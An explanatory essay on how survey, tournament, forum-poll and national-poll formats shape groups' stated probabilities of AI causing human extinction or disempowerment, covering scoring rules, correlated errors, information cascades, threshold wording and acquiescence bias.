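# How the way groups are asked changes their estimates of AI catastrophe

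## Why the way a group is asked can change its answer

An estimate of AI catastrophe is the probability someone gives that artificial intelligence will kill much or all of humanity, or permanently take control of the future from humans. Researchers, forecasting organisations and online forums have gathered such estimates from groups through polls, surveys, tournaments and expert panels. Elicitation means getting people to state a belief as a number or a vote, using a set procedure.

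Among three groups' median estimates, the highest is about 66 times the lowest. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting contests, mostly on questions resolved within two years) put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. AI researchers gave 5% for a similar outcome in a 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). Leaders in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent such outcomes, gave 25% in February 2026.

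The format can't account for that whole factor. The superforecasters' question covered only extinction, which the tournament's organisers defined as the human population falling below 5,000. The other two groups could also count disempowerment, in which humanity permanently loses control of its future, whether or not people survive. The AI researchers' question had no deadline. The superforecasters gave their final answers before ChatGPT came out, and the safety leaders answered more than three years after. The people also differ, since someone who thinks the danger is negligible is unlikely to choose a career in preventing it.

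Informal estimates use even looser definitions. People in the field call these estimates p(doom), a person's probability that AI leads to a very bad outcome. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use the term to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Forecasting studies use "catastrophe" more narrowly, for an event in which more than 10% of people alive die within five years. One person can, without contradiction, assign a low probability to extinction and a much higher one to loss of human control, and give either as their p(doom).

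Some questions don't produce a probability. In a survey covered by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. That is a policy preference, which can't be converted into a probability of extinction.

### Probability without a track record

An insurer can use a long record of floods to estimate that 1% of houses in a district will flood this year, but no such record exists for AI ending humanity. Any probability for that event is subjective, meaning that it is one person's degree of confidence, given what that person knows. For example, someone whose subjective probability of rain tomorrow is 5% should be indifferent between £5 now and a ticket that pays £100 if it rains.

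Two people can hold different subjective probabilities for the same event without either making a logical mistake. Logic constrains only how one person's probabilities fit together, and people sometimes violate even that constraint. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warn that forecasters can put a lower probability on a whole set of outcomes than on the parts that make it up.

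Probabilities can be consistent with one another and still be badly wrong, and only comparing them with outcomes can show this. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. If a forecaster has given 200 events a 10% chance, about 20 of them should have happened. Smaller probabilities take more resolved questions to check, and a "one in a thousand" forecast takes several thousand. A forecaster can also be calibrated without knowing much. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated.

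Scoring rules also reward telling likely events from unlikely ones. In the best-known rule, the Brier score, as Karger and colleagues give it, a forecaster who assigned probability *f* to what then happened scores 2(1 − *f*)², so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. A forecast of 80% for rain scores 0.08 if it rains and 1.28 if it stays dry. A forecaster who believes 80% and says so therefore expects a score of 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 1.28 = 0.32. Exaggerating to 95% would worsen the expected score to 0.365, and hedging down to 60% would worsen it to 0.40. In general, stating *q* while believing *p* adds 2(*q* − *p*)² to the expected score, so forecasters get their best expected score only by stating the probability they believe. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

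The penalty for misreporting is very small for low probabilities, where much of the dispute about AI lies. Someone who believes 5% and reports 0.4% adds only about 0.004 to their expected score. For existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, Karger and colleagues therefore propose a logarithmic rule, which scores the natural logarithm of *f*. Under this rule, a forecaster who gives a 0% chance to an event that then happens scores minus infinity, which no later forecasts can offset.

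Both rules break down for extinction, because nobody would be left to compute a score if AI ended humanity. Forecasters can see in advance that they will be scored only if humanity survives to 2100, so their best report is 0%, whatever they believe, and the rules no longer reward honesty. Survival would also be weak evidence about which forecast was better. Someone who puts the risk at 0.38% gives survival a probability of 99.62%, and someone who puts it at 25% gives survival 75%. Seeing humanity survive should therefore shift an onlooker's odds towards the lower figure by a factor of 99.62/75, or about 1.3.

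Organisers have looked for substitutes for scoring long-range forecasts against outcomes. One is to score people on questions that resolve soon and trust the long-range estimates of those who do well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports a test of this idea using the institute's 2022 tournament. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had known outcomes. Accuracy on those had a correlation close to zero with participants' estimates of long-term risk, so a good short-term record gave no reason to prefer the low estimates or the high ones. Another substitute is reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say. It gives feedback within days, but only on how well people predict others' opinions.

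In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed predictions of when AI will match people at most economically valuable work. They found that this field, like extinction forecasting, lacks resolved forecasts that could be used to calibrate forecasters.

### Four sources of difference

Even if no outcome can show which group is right, researchers can still ask why the groups' answers differ. The differences have four possible sources, which most published comparisons do not separate.

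Some of the difference is real disagreement. Sarma and colleagues conclude that differing definitions explain part of the dispute over AI timelines, but that much of it remains when people share the same definitions and information. People with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different views on timelines and risk. Discussion does not necessarily resolve these disagreements. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament discussed their views for four months, with rewards for good arguments, and neither group materially changed the other's views. A better questionnaire will not remove this kind of disagreement, and should not, because its purpose is to record it.

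Selection effects arise when the people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. Both the organiser's choice of whom to invite and each invitee's choice of whether to reply can cause this. Suppose that a fifth of a profession is seriously worried about AI, and that worried people are twice as likely to fill in a survey about it. Worried people will then make up a third of the replies, however many people are invited. Grace and colleagues had a response rate of 15%. They kept their invitations vague about the subject and offered payment, both of which should weaken this effect, and they found no sign of a large effect when they checked. This is only partly reassuring, because the views of the other 85% remain unknown.

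A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a change in wording or format that leaves the logical question the same. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A random half of their respondents gave the number of years until the chance reached set levels, such as 50%, and the other half gave the chance for set numbers of years. The estimated time to a 50% chance was 17 years in the first format and 34 in the second. Because respondents were assigned at random, neither selection nor real disagreement plausibly explains a gap that size. Replacing "extinction" with "extinction or disempowerment" changes the event itself, so a higher number in response is consistent and not a framing effect.

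The remaining source is influence between respondents. People who can see earlier votes, or who know a famous researcher's figure, may move their own estimates towards those numbers. A number that has this effect is called an anchor. Moving towards it need not be a mistake, because the earlier voter may know something. But the same set of answers can result whether respondents learned from one another or only copied.

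*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how hard it can be to tell why two groups' estimates differ. The audience at a Harvard event answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Before the event started, the audience's median answer was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among the researchers. To explain the gap, the paper notes that the audience was self-selected and drawn from a different population, that its question included an added phrase and offered answer bands instead of asking for a number, and that AI had progressed for more than two years between the surveys. All of these explanations are plausible, but the comparison can't show how much each contributed. That would take a study that varies one factor at a time.

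### What averaging can and cannot do

Such comparisons usually summarize a group's answers with a single number, either the mean or the median. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by how many there are, and the median is the middle answer when they are sorted. If five people say 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 80%, the median is 5% and the mean is about 19%. If the most worried person then lowers their answer from 80% to 20%, the mean drops to about 7% and the median stays at 5%.

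Estimates of AI catastrophe tend to be lopsided in this way because nobody can answer below zero to balance the people who answer 80%. The 1,321 researchers whose median estimate was 5% had a mean estimate of 16.2%. A journalist could truthfully report either number, and other formulas for combining answers can change the result further.

Combining answers helps because individual errors partly cancel. On the 38 resolved tournament questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast was more accurate than the typical individual's by roughly one standard deviation, a large gain. Errors cancel less when they are less independent, and the benefit can disappear quickly.

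Take the "right" answer to be the probability that a careful reasoner would reach with all the evidence available at the time. Each person misses it by some error. Assume that the errors average out to zero over many such exercises and have variance *s*², which is then the average squared size of a miss. Assume also that the errors of any two people have correlation *r*, between 0 (unrelated) and 1 (identical). One can then split each error into a common part with variance *rs*² and a private part with variance (1 − *r*)*s*². Averaging *n* answers divides the variance of the private part by *n*. It does nothing to the common part, which is the same in every answer. The mean of the group therefore has error variance

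*s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*].

With *n* = 100 and *r* = 0.3, the bracket is 0.3 + 0.007 = 0.307. For independent people it would be 1/*n*, so these 100 people are equivalent to 1/0.307, or about three, independent people. The table gives the same conversion for other cases.

| People in the group | Worth if *r* = 0 | Worth if *r* = 0.05 | Worth if *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 2.7 |
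| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 3.3 |

At a correlation of 0.3 between respondents, those after the first few dozen add almost no information. Even at 0.05, a thousand people provide only as much information as fewer than twenty independent respondents.

The value 0.3 is only an illustration. Nobody can measure *r* for estimates of extinction, because nobody knows the right answer from which to measure the errors. The spread of the answers doesn't reveal *r* either, because it reflects only the respondents' private errors and not the error they share. An analyst who calculates a margin of error from that spread will therefore make it too narrow, and it will be especially narrow if the respondents have influenced one another into agreement. In the example with a hundred people, the analyst would calculate a variance of 0.007*s*² when the true figure is 0.307*s*², and would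 publish a margin between six and seven times too narrow.

Respondents' errors can also be correlated when each person answers alone, because people who trained in the same departments and read the same essays will tend to make some of the same mistakes. Collecting answers privately stops respondents from copying one another during the survey, but it doesn't remove the effects of their shared background.

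Averaging does not remove an error that everyone shares. If a widely read argument has pushed every respondent's estimate ten percentage points too high, the mean and median will also be ten points too high, even with a million respondents. Agreement between separate groups is weak protection against this, and Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock concede that teams that converge under reciprocal scoring may share a misconception. The 2022 tournament gave an example on questions that have since resolved. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and domain experts 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Both groups had underestimated progress, and recruiting more forecasters like them would not have made the average more accurate.

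## Polls where votes and names are visible: LessWrong in 2023 and 2025

In a poll with open voting, people see earlier votes, and sometimes the voters' names, before they answer. This can lead respondents to share the same errors, which averaging can't remove. LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI founded by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, has hosted several of these polls. Its users argued about the format while they were using it, in one thread from 2023 and another from 2025.

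### Propositions, reactions and early votes

In the 2023 thread, any user could post a proposition, and others clicked "agree" or "disagree" beneath it. LessWrong calls these clicks reactions and shows the number and names of the users who made them. Users could separately upvote a proposition to show that they wanted to read a debate about it. The organiser designed the thread to find topics for written dialogues, not to estimate probabilities.

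Many of the propositions were about AI. One was that AI is very unlikely to destroy humanity's long-term potential without also causing extinction. Many people disagreed, and a reader asked whether they expected an inescapable dystopia. Another user replied that an AI in control of the future might do things with humanity too strange to count as either extinction or dystopia. The vote count could not show which of these outcomes the people who disagreed had in mind.

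One participant, who liked the thread a great deal, asked for two changes. The more important was to collect all the propositions before voting opened, because early ones had the unfair advantage of being on the page longer and reaching more people. The other was to hide the votes from each user until that user had voted. The participant found it hard to ignore the counts and the names of particular people.

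An experiment on another website suggests that this difficulty is common. Over five months, three researchers added false votes to comments on a news site similar to Reddit (MIT News, *How online ratings affect your judgment*). The experiment covered 101,281 comments, and the researchers assigned the false votes at random, so differences in quality could not explain the results. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik et al., 2013) reports that a false upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote the comment and raised its final rating by 25% on average. False downvotes had no such lasting effect, because other users corrected them with upvotes.

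Part of this effect came from turnout, because comments with altered ratings attracted more voters and people on that site tended to vote up. An early vote can therefore change a total without changing anyone's opinion. The effect also varied by topic. According to MIT News, people followed earlier upvotes on politics, business, and culture and society, but not on other topics, including economics and IT. A question about AI and extinction could plausibly belong to either group, and rating a comment is a different task from judging whether a claim is true.

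The news site did not sort comments by popularity, but LessWrong did. *Meta*, a LessWrong post about the forum's own voting system, points out that such sorting should make the bias worse, because an upvoted comment moves up the page, where more people see it and can vote for it. The participant who wanted all propositions collected in advance worried about a similar head start.

Organisers can also influence a vote by publishing partial results. *LessWrong Poll on AGI* invited users to vote on Pol.is, a website that groups voters by their answers. While voting was still open, the post listed early results, including that one group agreed that the chance of an AI takeover was below 15%. One reader jokingly declared loyalty to "Group A", then noticed that the software had swapped the groups' labels. Anyone who voted after reading the post knew which answers went with which group.

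### From "15%+" to "all-too-plausibly"

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about AI risk, then posted *Statement of Support for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) on LessWrong and invited users to endorse it.

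The first version called the book's thesis "basically right" and summarized it as a "terrifyingly high (15%+) chance" that superintelligence, if built in the next decade or two, would soon kill everyone. A commenter called this summary absurd, since the book makes a much stronger claim, and asked why Shapira had chosen 15% and not 80% or 95%.

The same commenter was "basically on the fence" about endorsing even the weak version. They put the chance of an AI takeover at about 45%, and the chance of human extinction if a takeover happened at about 30%. Multiplied together, these give about a 13.5% chance of extinction through a takeover, just under Shapira's 15%.

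Even this does not settle how the commenter should have voted. Shapira's 15% applied only if someone built superintelligence within the next decade or two, and the commenter's 45% had no such condition. Suppose that all the takeover risk comes from superintelligence built in that period. If the chance of anyone building it by then is 80%, the chance of extinction if someone does is 13.5/0.8, or about 17%, and the commenter should agree with the statement. If the chance of someone building it is 95%, the result is about 14%, and the commenter should disagree. The correct vote changes at 90%, and the poll did not record how likely the commenter thought it was that someone would build superintelligence in that period.

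Shapira responded by replacing the number with the book's own language. The thesis was now that superintelligence built with anything like current methods will cause human extinction, and the revised *Statement of Support* described it as "likely, or at least all-too-plausibly right". This was closer to the book but made votes harder to interpret. "Likely" suggests a probability above one half, while "all-too-plausibly" could cover 13.5% or less, and "or at least" means that accepting the weaker phrase was enough to agree. Every agree-or-disagree question about a probability has a cut-off, and here each voter had to guess it. One user objected that whether to agree depended on what probabilities the phrase implied.

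Shapira told people who were unsure that they could count themselves as non-supporters, flip a coin or stay out of the poll. He wanted to count those who saw no grey area, and thought they might be a majority. But his three suggestions lead to different results. In a hypothetical group of 100 readers, 45 clearly agree, 25 clearly disagree and 30 are unsure. Support is 45% if the unsure readers vote "disagree", about 60% if they flip coins and 64% if they abstain.

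Besides a judgement about extinction, the full statement also asked supporters to agree that the world would be better if the book became a bestseller and that people underrate MIRI's work. The commenter on the fence thought the point about the bestseller was probably right, and considered MIRI's arguments underrated but its technical work overrated by LessWrong readers. Another user had bought two extra copies of the book to give away, but did not want to be described as supporting MIRI or any particular book. Shapira later added a comment for people to vote on that kept only the thesis, though it still began with "I support".

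Users who broadly endorsed the thesis held different views. One had a p(doom) of about 60% and called the book's title "more true than not". Another put the probability of a takeover above 80% once AI reached a certain level of general ability, but thought humanity might survive without control over its future. An "agree" reaction from either user would have looked the same.

### Revealing agreement or creating it

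Shapira wanted to build mutual knowledge, in which people in a group know what the others believe and know that the others know it too. He thought many or most LessWrong users already accepted the book's thesis. He argued that newcomers could not tell this from the front page because its voting system favoured interesting posts, including well-written criticisms of the book. His model was a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, in which prominent researchers and industry leaders called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. He still cited it whenever someone told him that nobody serious worried about extinction.

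A critic in the thread replied that the 2023 statement had worked because the public deferred to the people who signed it. The critic argued that only LessWrong users cared what LessWrong users thought, so a statement from them would mostly persuade other users. Some would sign because many others had, the longer list would persuade more users, and the result would be groupthink. The critic added that if this was unlikely to happen, Shapira's plan was unlikely to work at all.

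Shapira did not accept that outsiders ignored the forum. If they did, he said, his case would be about half as strong, but mutual knowledge would still help the members themselves. He has a point, because a statement can be useful without changing anyone's estimate. Someone who privately agrees may speak more freely after learning that hundreds of others do too. But people can get this benefit by seeing the total after the vote, while the critic's feedback loop operates when they are still deciding. A poll that hid its results until it closed would therefore keep the mutual knowledge and greatly reduce the feedback.

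Wording can also produce agreement before anyone votes. A commenter on *Making legible that many experts think we are not on track*, another LessWrong post, advised organisers to ask leading researchers what they would be willing to sign, then draft a statement around their answers. The commenter thought the Center for AI Safety had probably worked this way. This method almost guarantees many signatures. The signatures show that those people accept a particular sentence, but not what share of their profession agrees with them or how high they think the risk is.

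### How two votes can decide a thousand

The feedback loop the critic feared can occur even if nobody is gullible. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and each person studies it privately and reaches a conclusion that is right 70% of the time. People vote in turn and can see all earlier votes.

Ann votes first. She has concluded that the claim is true, so she votes "agree". Bill sees her vote. If he had concluded that the claim was false, his evidence and hers would cancel out, and we can assume he would then follow his own conclusion and vote "disagree". So when Bill votes "agree", everyone can infer that he privately reached the same conclusion as Ann.

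Carol has concluded that the claim is false. Each private conclusion in favour of the claim multiplies the odds that it is true by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each one against multiplies them by 3/7. Starting from even odds, Carol gets

7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7 = 7/3,

which is a probability of 70% that the claim is true. She should therefore vote "agree", against her own conclusion. Had she concluded that the claim was true, she would also have voted "agree". Her vote would be the same either way, so it tells later voters nothing. The next voter is in exactly Carol's position, and so is everyone after that. A thousand votes to agree would then contain the evidence of two people.

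Economists call this an information cascade. Abhijit Banerjee published a model of such herding in 1992, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch.

Cascades can easily settle on the wrong answer. If the claim is false, the probability that Ann and Bill both wrongly conclude it is true is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and the probability that both correctly conclude it is false is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If they disagree, their evidence cancels and the next two voters start afresh. The group therefore ends up wrong with probability 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%, and adding voters does not reduce this. If 101 people voted privately and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong less than once in 50,000 polls. Real voters' errors are not independent, so private voting would do worse than that, but the result would still be based on more than two people's evidence.

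Cascades form because a vote shows so little of what the voter knows. If Carol gave a probability instead, she would answer 70% after concluding that the claim was false, and about 93% after concluding that it was true. Anyone reading her answer could work out what she had found. This supports the critic's suggestion in the 2025 thread that people respond to claims with LessWrong's probability reactions, which let them attach a percentage. These reactions would also have distinguished the user at 60% from the one at 13.5%.

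Averaging visible probabilities can still mislead. Ann would say 70%, Bill about 84% and Carol 70%, for a mean of about 75%, but their combined evidence supports only 70%. The mean is too high because Bill's and Carol's answers already include Ann's evidence, so averaging counts it three times.

### What happens when people see others' estimates

Carol follows the rules of probability exactly. Real people might trust their own conclusions either more or less than she does. Experiments with factual questions show what people do in practice, and whether the group's answer gets better or worse.

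In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12. Students sat in separate cubicles and estimated quantities such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. They answered each question five times and earned money for answers close to the truth. Between rounds, they saw the group's average, everyone's answers, or no information about the others' answers, depending on the question.

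Students who saw others' answers gave more similar estimates, but the groups' collective estimates did not become significantly more accurate. The true value also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, and students became more confident. This happened without discussion, status differences or any reward for conforming.

People can converge without the group's estimate improving. For example, if the true value is 100 and two people guess 60 and 120, their mean is 90. After seeing each other's guesses, they move to 80 and 100. Each is now closer to the truth, but the mean is still 90. The range has narrowed from 60–120, with the truth well inside it, to 80–100, with the truth at its edge. To an onlooker, the narrower range makes the group's estimate look more accurate than before, although it isn't.

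The choice of which average to display also matters. Lorenz and colleagues showed students the arithmetic mean, which a few enormous guesses had inflated. For the murder question, the mean of all first guesses was 838, the median was 170 and the correct answer was 198. Because most people had guessed too low, seeing the inflated mean happened to push them in the right direction. Estimates of AI catastrophe are similarly lopsided, so displaying the mean in a poll could pull people's estimates upwards where displaying the median would not, though nobody knows which would bring them closer to the truth.

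A larger experiment found that seeing others' answers can help. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) describes a study of 1,360 people recruited online, which Becker and two colleagues first published in 2017. Participants estimated quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar or the percentage of people in a photograph wearing hats. In each network of 40, people answered once alone and then twice more after seeing the average answer of those they were connected to. Everyone in the decentralised networks had the same number of connections, while the centralised networks each had one randomly chosen person with many more than the others. People in control groups revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

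| Condition | Change in error of the group mean | Change in error of the group median |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | −10% | −12% |
| Centralised, central person's answer pulled towards the truth | −43% | −48% |
| Centralised, central person's answer pulled away from the truth | +19% | +32% |
| Control | no significant change | no significant change |

Taken together, the centralised networks did not reliably become more or less accurate, because the change in each group depended on whether the central person moved it towards the correct answer. The decentralised networks improved because people whose first answers were more accurate tended to change them less, which gave those answers more influence over the final average. Becker argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement of this size.

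Other evidence also suggests that influence among equals can be useful. *On the graph theory of majority illusions* (2025) cites studies in which decentralised networks reduced people's biases about climate change and the risks of smoking. But in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022), Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect depends on how the group's first answers are distributed, as well as on the shape of the network.

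LessWrong resembles a centralised network more than a decentralised one. Users can see who reacted, and some users have far more influence than others. In 2025 they were voting on a book co-written by the forum's founder. The process that helped Becker's decentralised groups may not work for AI risk either. Someone who has looked carefully at a jar of sweets has a good reason to stick to an estimate. People may refuse to change their minds about extinction because they know more, or because they have staked a career or a reputation on one answer, and we can't tell which without an outcome to check their estimates against.

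### Hiding names, counts or both

Shapira liked the critic's idea of a neutral post listing direct quotations from the book for people to react to. He thought it would give a stronger signal of the community's agreement, and wondered whether the votes should be anonymous. LessWrong already allows both anonymous and named responses, since ordinary votes on posts are anonymous and reactions show who left them.

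Becker distinguishes conforming to avoid disapproval from changing one's mind because other people's answers are evidence. Removing names should reduce the first kind of influence but leave the second. He cites a 1955 experiment by Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard, in which people still conformed when they exchanged answers anonymously, though much less. The students in Zurich influenced one another without any names, and Carol would vote the same way if she knew only that two strangers had agreed. To prevent a cascade, organisers have to hide the counts until people have answered. They can still share anonymous results between rounds, as Delphi studies do, if they keep everyone's first answers.

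One weakness of probability reactions is that people may not use them literally. In *Benito's Shortform Feed*, Benito explains why LessWrong removed 11 of its older reactions. One of them, "I'd bet this is false", almost never led to a bet, and people mostly used it to disagree more forcefully. Someone who clicks 99% on a claim about extinction may likewise be showing strong feeling, and other readers can see who clicked.

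Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of how visible votes affect answers about AI risk. A forum could run one with little effort by hiding vote counts and names from a random half of its users until they had voted, then comparing the two halves' answers. This would show how much seeing other people's votes changes answers, but not whether it makes them more accurate.

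## Agree-or-disagree questions and hidden thresholds: forum sliders and national polls

Hiding earlier votes stops people from copying one another, but it doesn't tell them how high their probability should be to click "agree". A threshold question records only whether a person's probability is above or below a threshold. The organiser may state the threshold, like the 15% that LessWrong users argued over in 2025, or leave each respondent to guess it.

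### Sliders with no marked midpoint

In 2025 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can, ran several polls in which users placed themselves on a slider from "disagree" to "agree". The site showed their positions as percentages, such as "70% disagree". Two of the statements were "Bioweapons are an existential risk" and "AGI by 2028 is more likely than not", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means, roughly, AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. Neither poll measures the risk of an AI catastrophe, but both are useful because voters explained in the comments how they had read the statements, which respondents to national polls seldom get to do.

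The organiser gave no probability for the midpoint of the bioweapons slider. One voter read the statement as true if there was any real chance, however small, that bioweapons would cause extinction. Another put the midpoint at 1 in 30, using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of the existential risk from pandemics. The organiser had been wondering whether bioweapons could wipe out humanity at all, and later said that for a formal debate he would have written "more than 5% extinction risk this century". Someone who puts the risk at 4% should agree with the statement under either voter's reading but disagree with the organiser's later wording. Voters also disagreed about which risks were biological and which were AI risks. One counted people using AI to build bioweapons as biological risk, but not an AI with harmful goals of its own using them. Another thought that nearly all the existential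 risk from biology came through AI and was better classed as AI risk.

The AGI statement did have a threshold, at 50%, but the slider made it hard to use. A voter who put the chance at about 40% thought this arguably called for full disagreement, since they did not believe AGI by 2028 was more likely than not. They settled on weak disagreement because 40% is close to 50%. If positions on the slider stand for probabilities, a 40% forecast belongs at "20% disagree". But the same forecast could go anywhere on the disagree side if positions stand for how sure the voter is that the statement is false. The voter had not read the organiser's linked definition of AGI, a fairly easy set of tests from the forecasting site Metaculus. They said 50% or more was fair for that definition, which would move their vote to the agree side.

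Another slider poll on the forum avoided some of this by tying marks on the line to written scenarios, so a reader can tell what each vote meant. Voters picked the mildest scenario they would still call doom. Only 21 people answered, and about 80% of them did not count disempowerment.

### The same two groups at different thresholds

Even when everyone knows the threshold, the share of people above it can be a poor guide to what the group believes. Suppose the five members of group A put the risk of catastrophe at 5%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 60%, and all five members of group B put it at 12%.

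| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| "Is the risk above 10%?" | 20% yes | 100% yes |
| "Is the risk at least 10%?" | 60% yes | 100% yes |
| "Is the risk above 15%?" | 20% yes | 0% yes |
| Mean estimate | 18% | 12% |
| Median estimate | 10% | 12% |

At a threshold of 10%, everyone in group B looks worried and most of group A does not, although group A has the higher mean. At 15% the order reverses, even though nobody has changed their mind. Replacing "above 10%" with "at least 10%" triples the number of people in group A who say yes, because two of them gave exactly 10%. People often answer in round numbers, so this can easily happen in a real poll.

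To work out a mean from threshold questions, a pollster would have to ask about every level, and a poll with a single threshold gives the share of people above only one. In group A, everyone's estimate is above any level up to 5%, 60% of people's estimates are above any level between 5% and 10%, and 20% are above any level between 10% and 60%. Multiplying each share by the width of its range and adding the results gives 5 + 3 + 10 = 18, the mean in percent.

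### From 76% to 4% in national polls

National polls on AI and extinction mostly leave their thresholds unstated. In a 2026 poll of 3,008 registered US voters, reported in The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Three years earlier, 47.9% of US adults had agreed with nearly the same claim, that "AI is likely to cause human extinction", according to *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024).

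Other 2023 polls of Americans widen the range of results. The highest figure comes from *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, published by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation. The lowest figures come from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that asked altered versions of some questions from the polling company YouGov.

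| Answer | Respondents | Source | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race | 1,001 voters, July 2023 | AIPI | 76% |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 1,099 adults, May–July 2023 | Anthis and colleagues | 51.5% |
| Agree that AI is likely to cause human extinction | 1,099 adults, May–July 2023 | Anthis and colleagues | 47.9% |
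| AI is very or somewhat likely to cause extinction, no deadline | YouGov poll, early 2023 | Rethink Priorities | 44% |
| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 3,008 voters, May–June 2026 | The Argument | 27% |
| Extinction from AI is at least moderately likely within 50 years | 2,444 adults, April 2023 | Rethink Priorities | 22% |
| Extinction from AI is at least moderately likely within 10 years | 2,444 adults, April 2023 | Rethink Priorities | 9% |
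| AI is the most likely cause of extinction, chosen from a list | 2,444 adults, April 2023 | Rethink Priorities | 4% |

Much of this spread comes from compatible answers. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can also agree that AI "could eventually" threaten humanity. Fewer people should expect an event within 10 years than within 50. Someone who thinks extinction has a 20% chance of being caused by AI and a 25% chance of being caused by nuclear war will choose nuclear war when asked to pick the most likely cause from a list.

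The word "concerned" is harder to interpret. Rethink Priorities notes that respondents may be reporting how probable they think extinction is, how bad it would be, how anxious they feel about it, or some mixture. In *AI Public Opinion Polling*, Ready Research's compilation of published polls, agreement averages 54% on three questions about concern over extinction and 28.2% on five questions about how people perceive the risk. Different organisations asked these questions, partly in different countries, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

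Writers who summarise the polls often treat "likely", "concerned" and "could" as interchangeable. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* describes the 48% who agreed that extinction was likely as people who "are concerned that" it is. The Argument's headline replaces "likely" with "could".

The gap between 47.9% and 27% is the most puzzling, because the two claims are so alike. Public fear may have fallen by almost half, though that would be odd in three years when AI became far more capable. The samples also differ, since one was of adults and the other of registered voters. The calculation of the higher figure explains another part of the gap, because *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023), the first report on that survey, reports agreement only among people who had an opinion. If 15% had none, for example, 47.9% would shrink to about 41% of the whole sample.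 The answer scale also had three degrees of agreement, three of disagreement and no neutral point, so anyone who leaned slightly towards the claim counted as agreeing with it.

### The pull towards "agree"

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them, which survey researchers call acquiescence. If a fifth of respondents do this, and 30% of the rest think AI is likely to cause extinction, then 20% + 0.8 × 30% = 44% of respondents will agree with a statement saying so.

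A pollster can detect the problem by giving the opposite statement, that AI is unlikely to cause extinction, to a random half of the sample. In the example, 76% would agree with it (20% + 0.8 × 70%). The two results add up to 120%, and the extra 20 points are the share of people who agree with anything.

Anthis and colleagues did not include that opposite statement, but another of their results limits how much acquiescence can explain. Acquiescence alone could raise agreement from 27% to 47.9% only if about 29% of respondents would agree with anything. In the same survey, only 26.8% agreed that they supported legal rights for robots and AIs, so at most 26.8% would agree with anything, which is slightly too few to explain the whole gap. Acquiescence could still account for a good part of it, especially among people who had never thought about the subject.

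Other answers in the survey fit a modest effect. While 47.9% agreed that AI was likely to cause extinction, 57.2% agreed that humanity would be able to control powerful AI systems. These add up to 105%, so some people probably agreed with both. Both could be true, since humans could use an AI they controlled to kill everyone.

Asking people whether they "support or oppose" something reduces the problem, because neither answer is "yes". Anthis and colleagues used this format to ask about a six-month pause in some AI development. Support was 69.1% when the question included an argument for the pause and 65.9% when it included the critics' argument. The one-sided introductions therefore changed opinion on a pause fairly little, though this doesn't show that the same would be true of opinion on extinction.

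### What "likely" means in numbers

Someone who sincerely calls extinction likely may have almost any probability in mind. Some organisations define the word; the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, reserves it for probabilities of at least 66%. Without a shared definition, even professionals mean different things by the same phrase. In a 1964 essay, the CIA analyst Sherman Kent recalled an intelligence report that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

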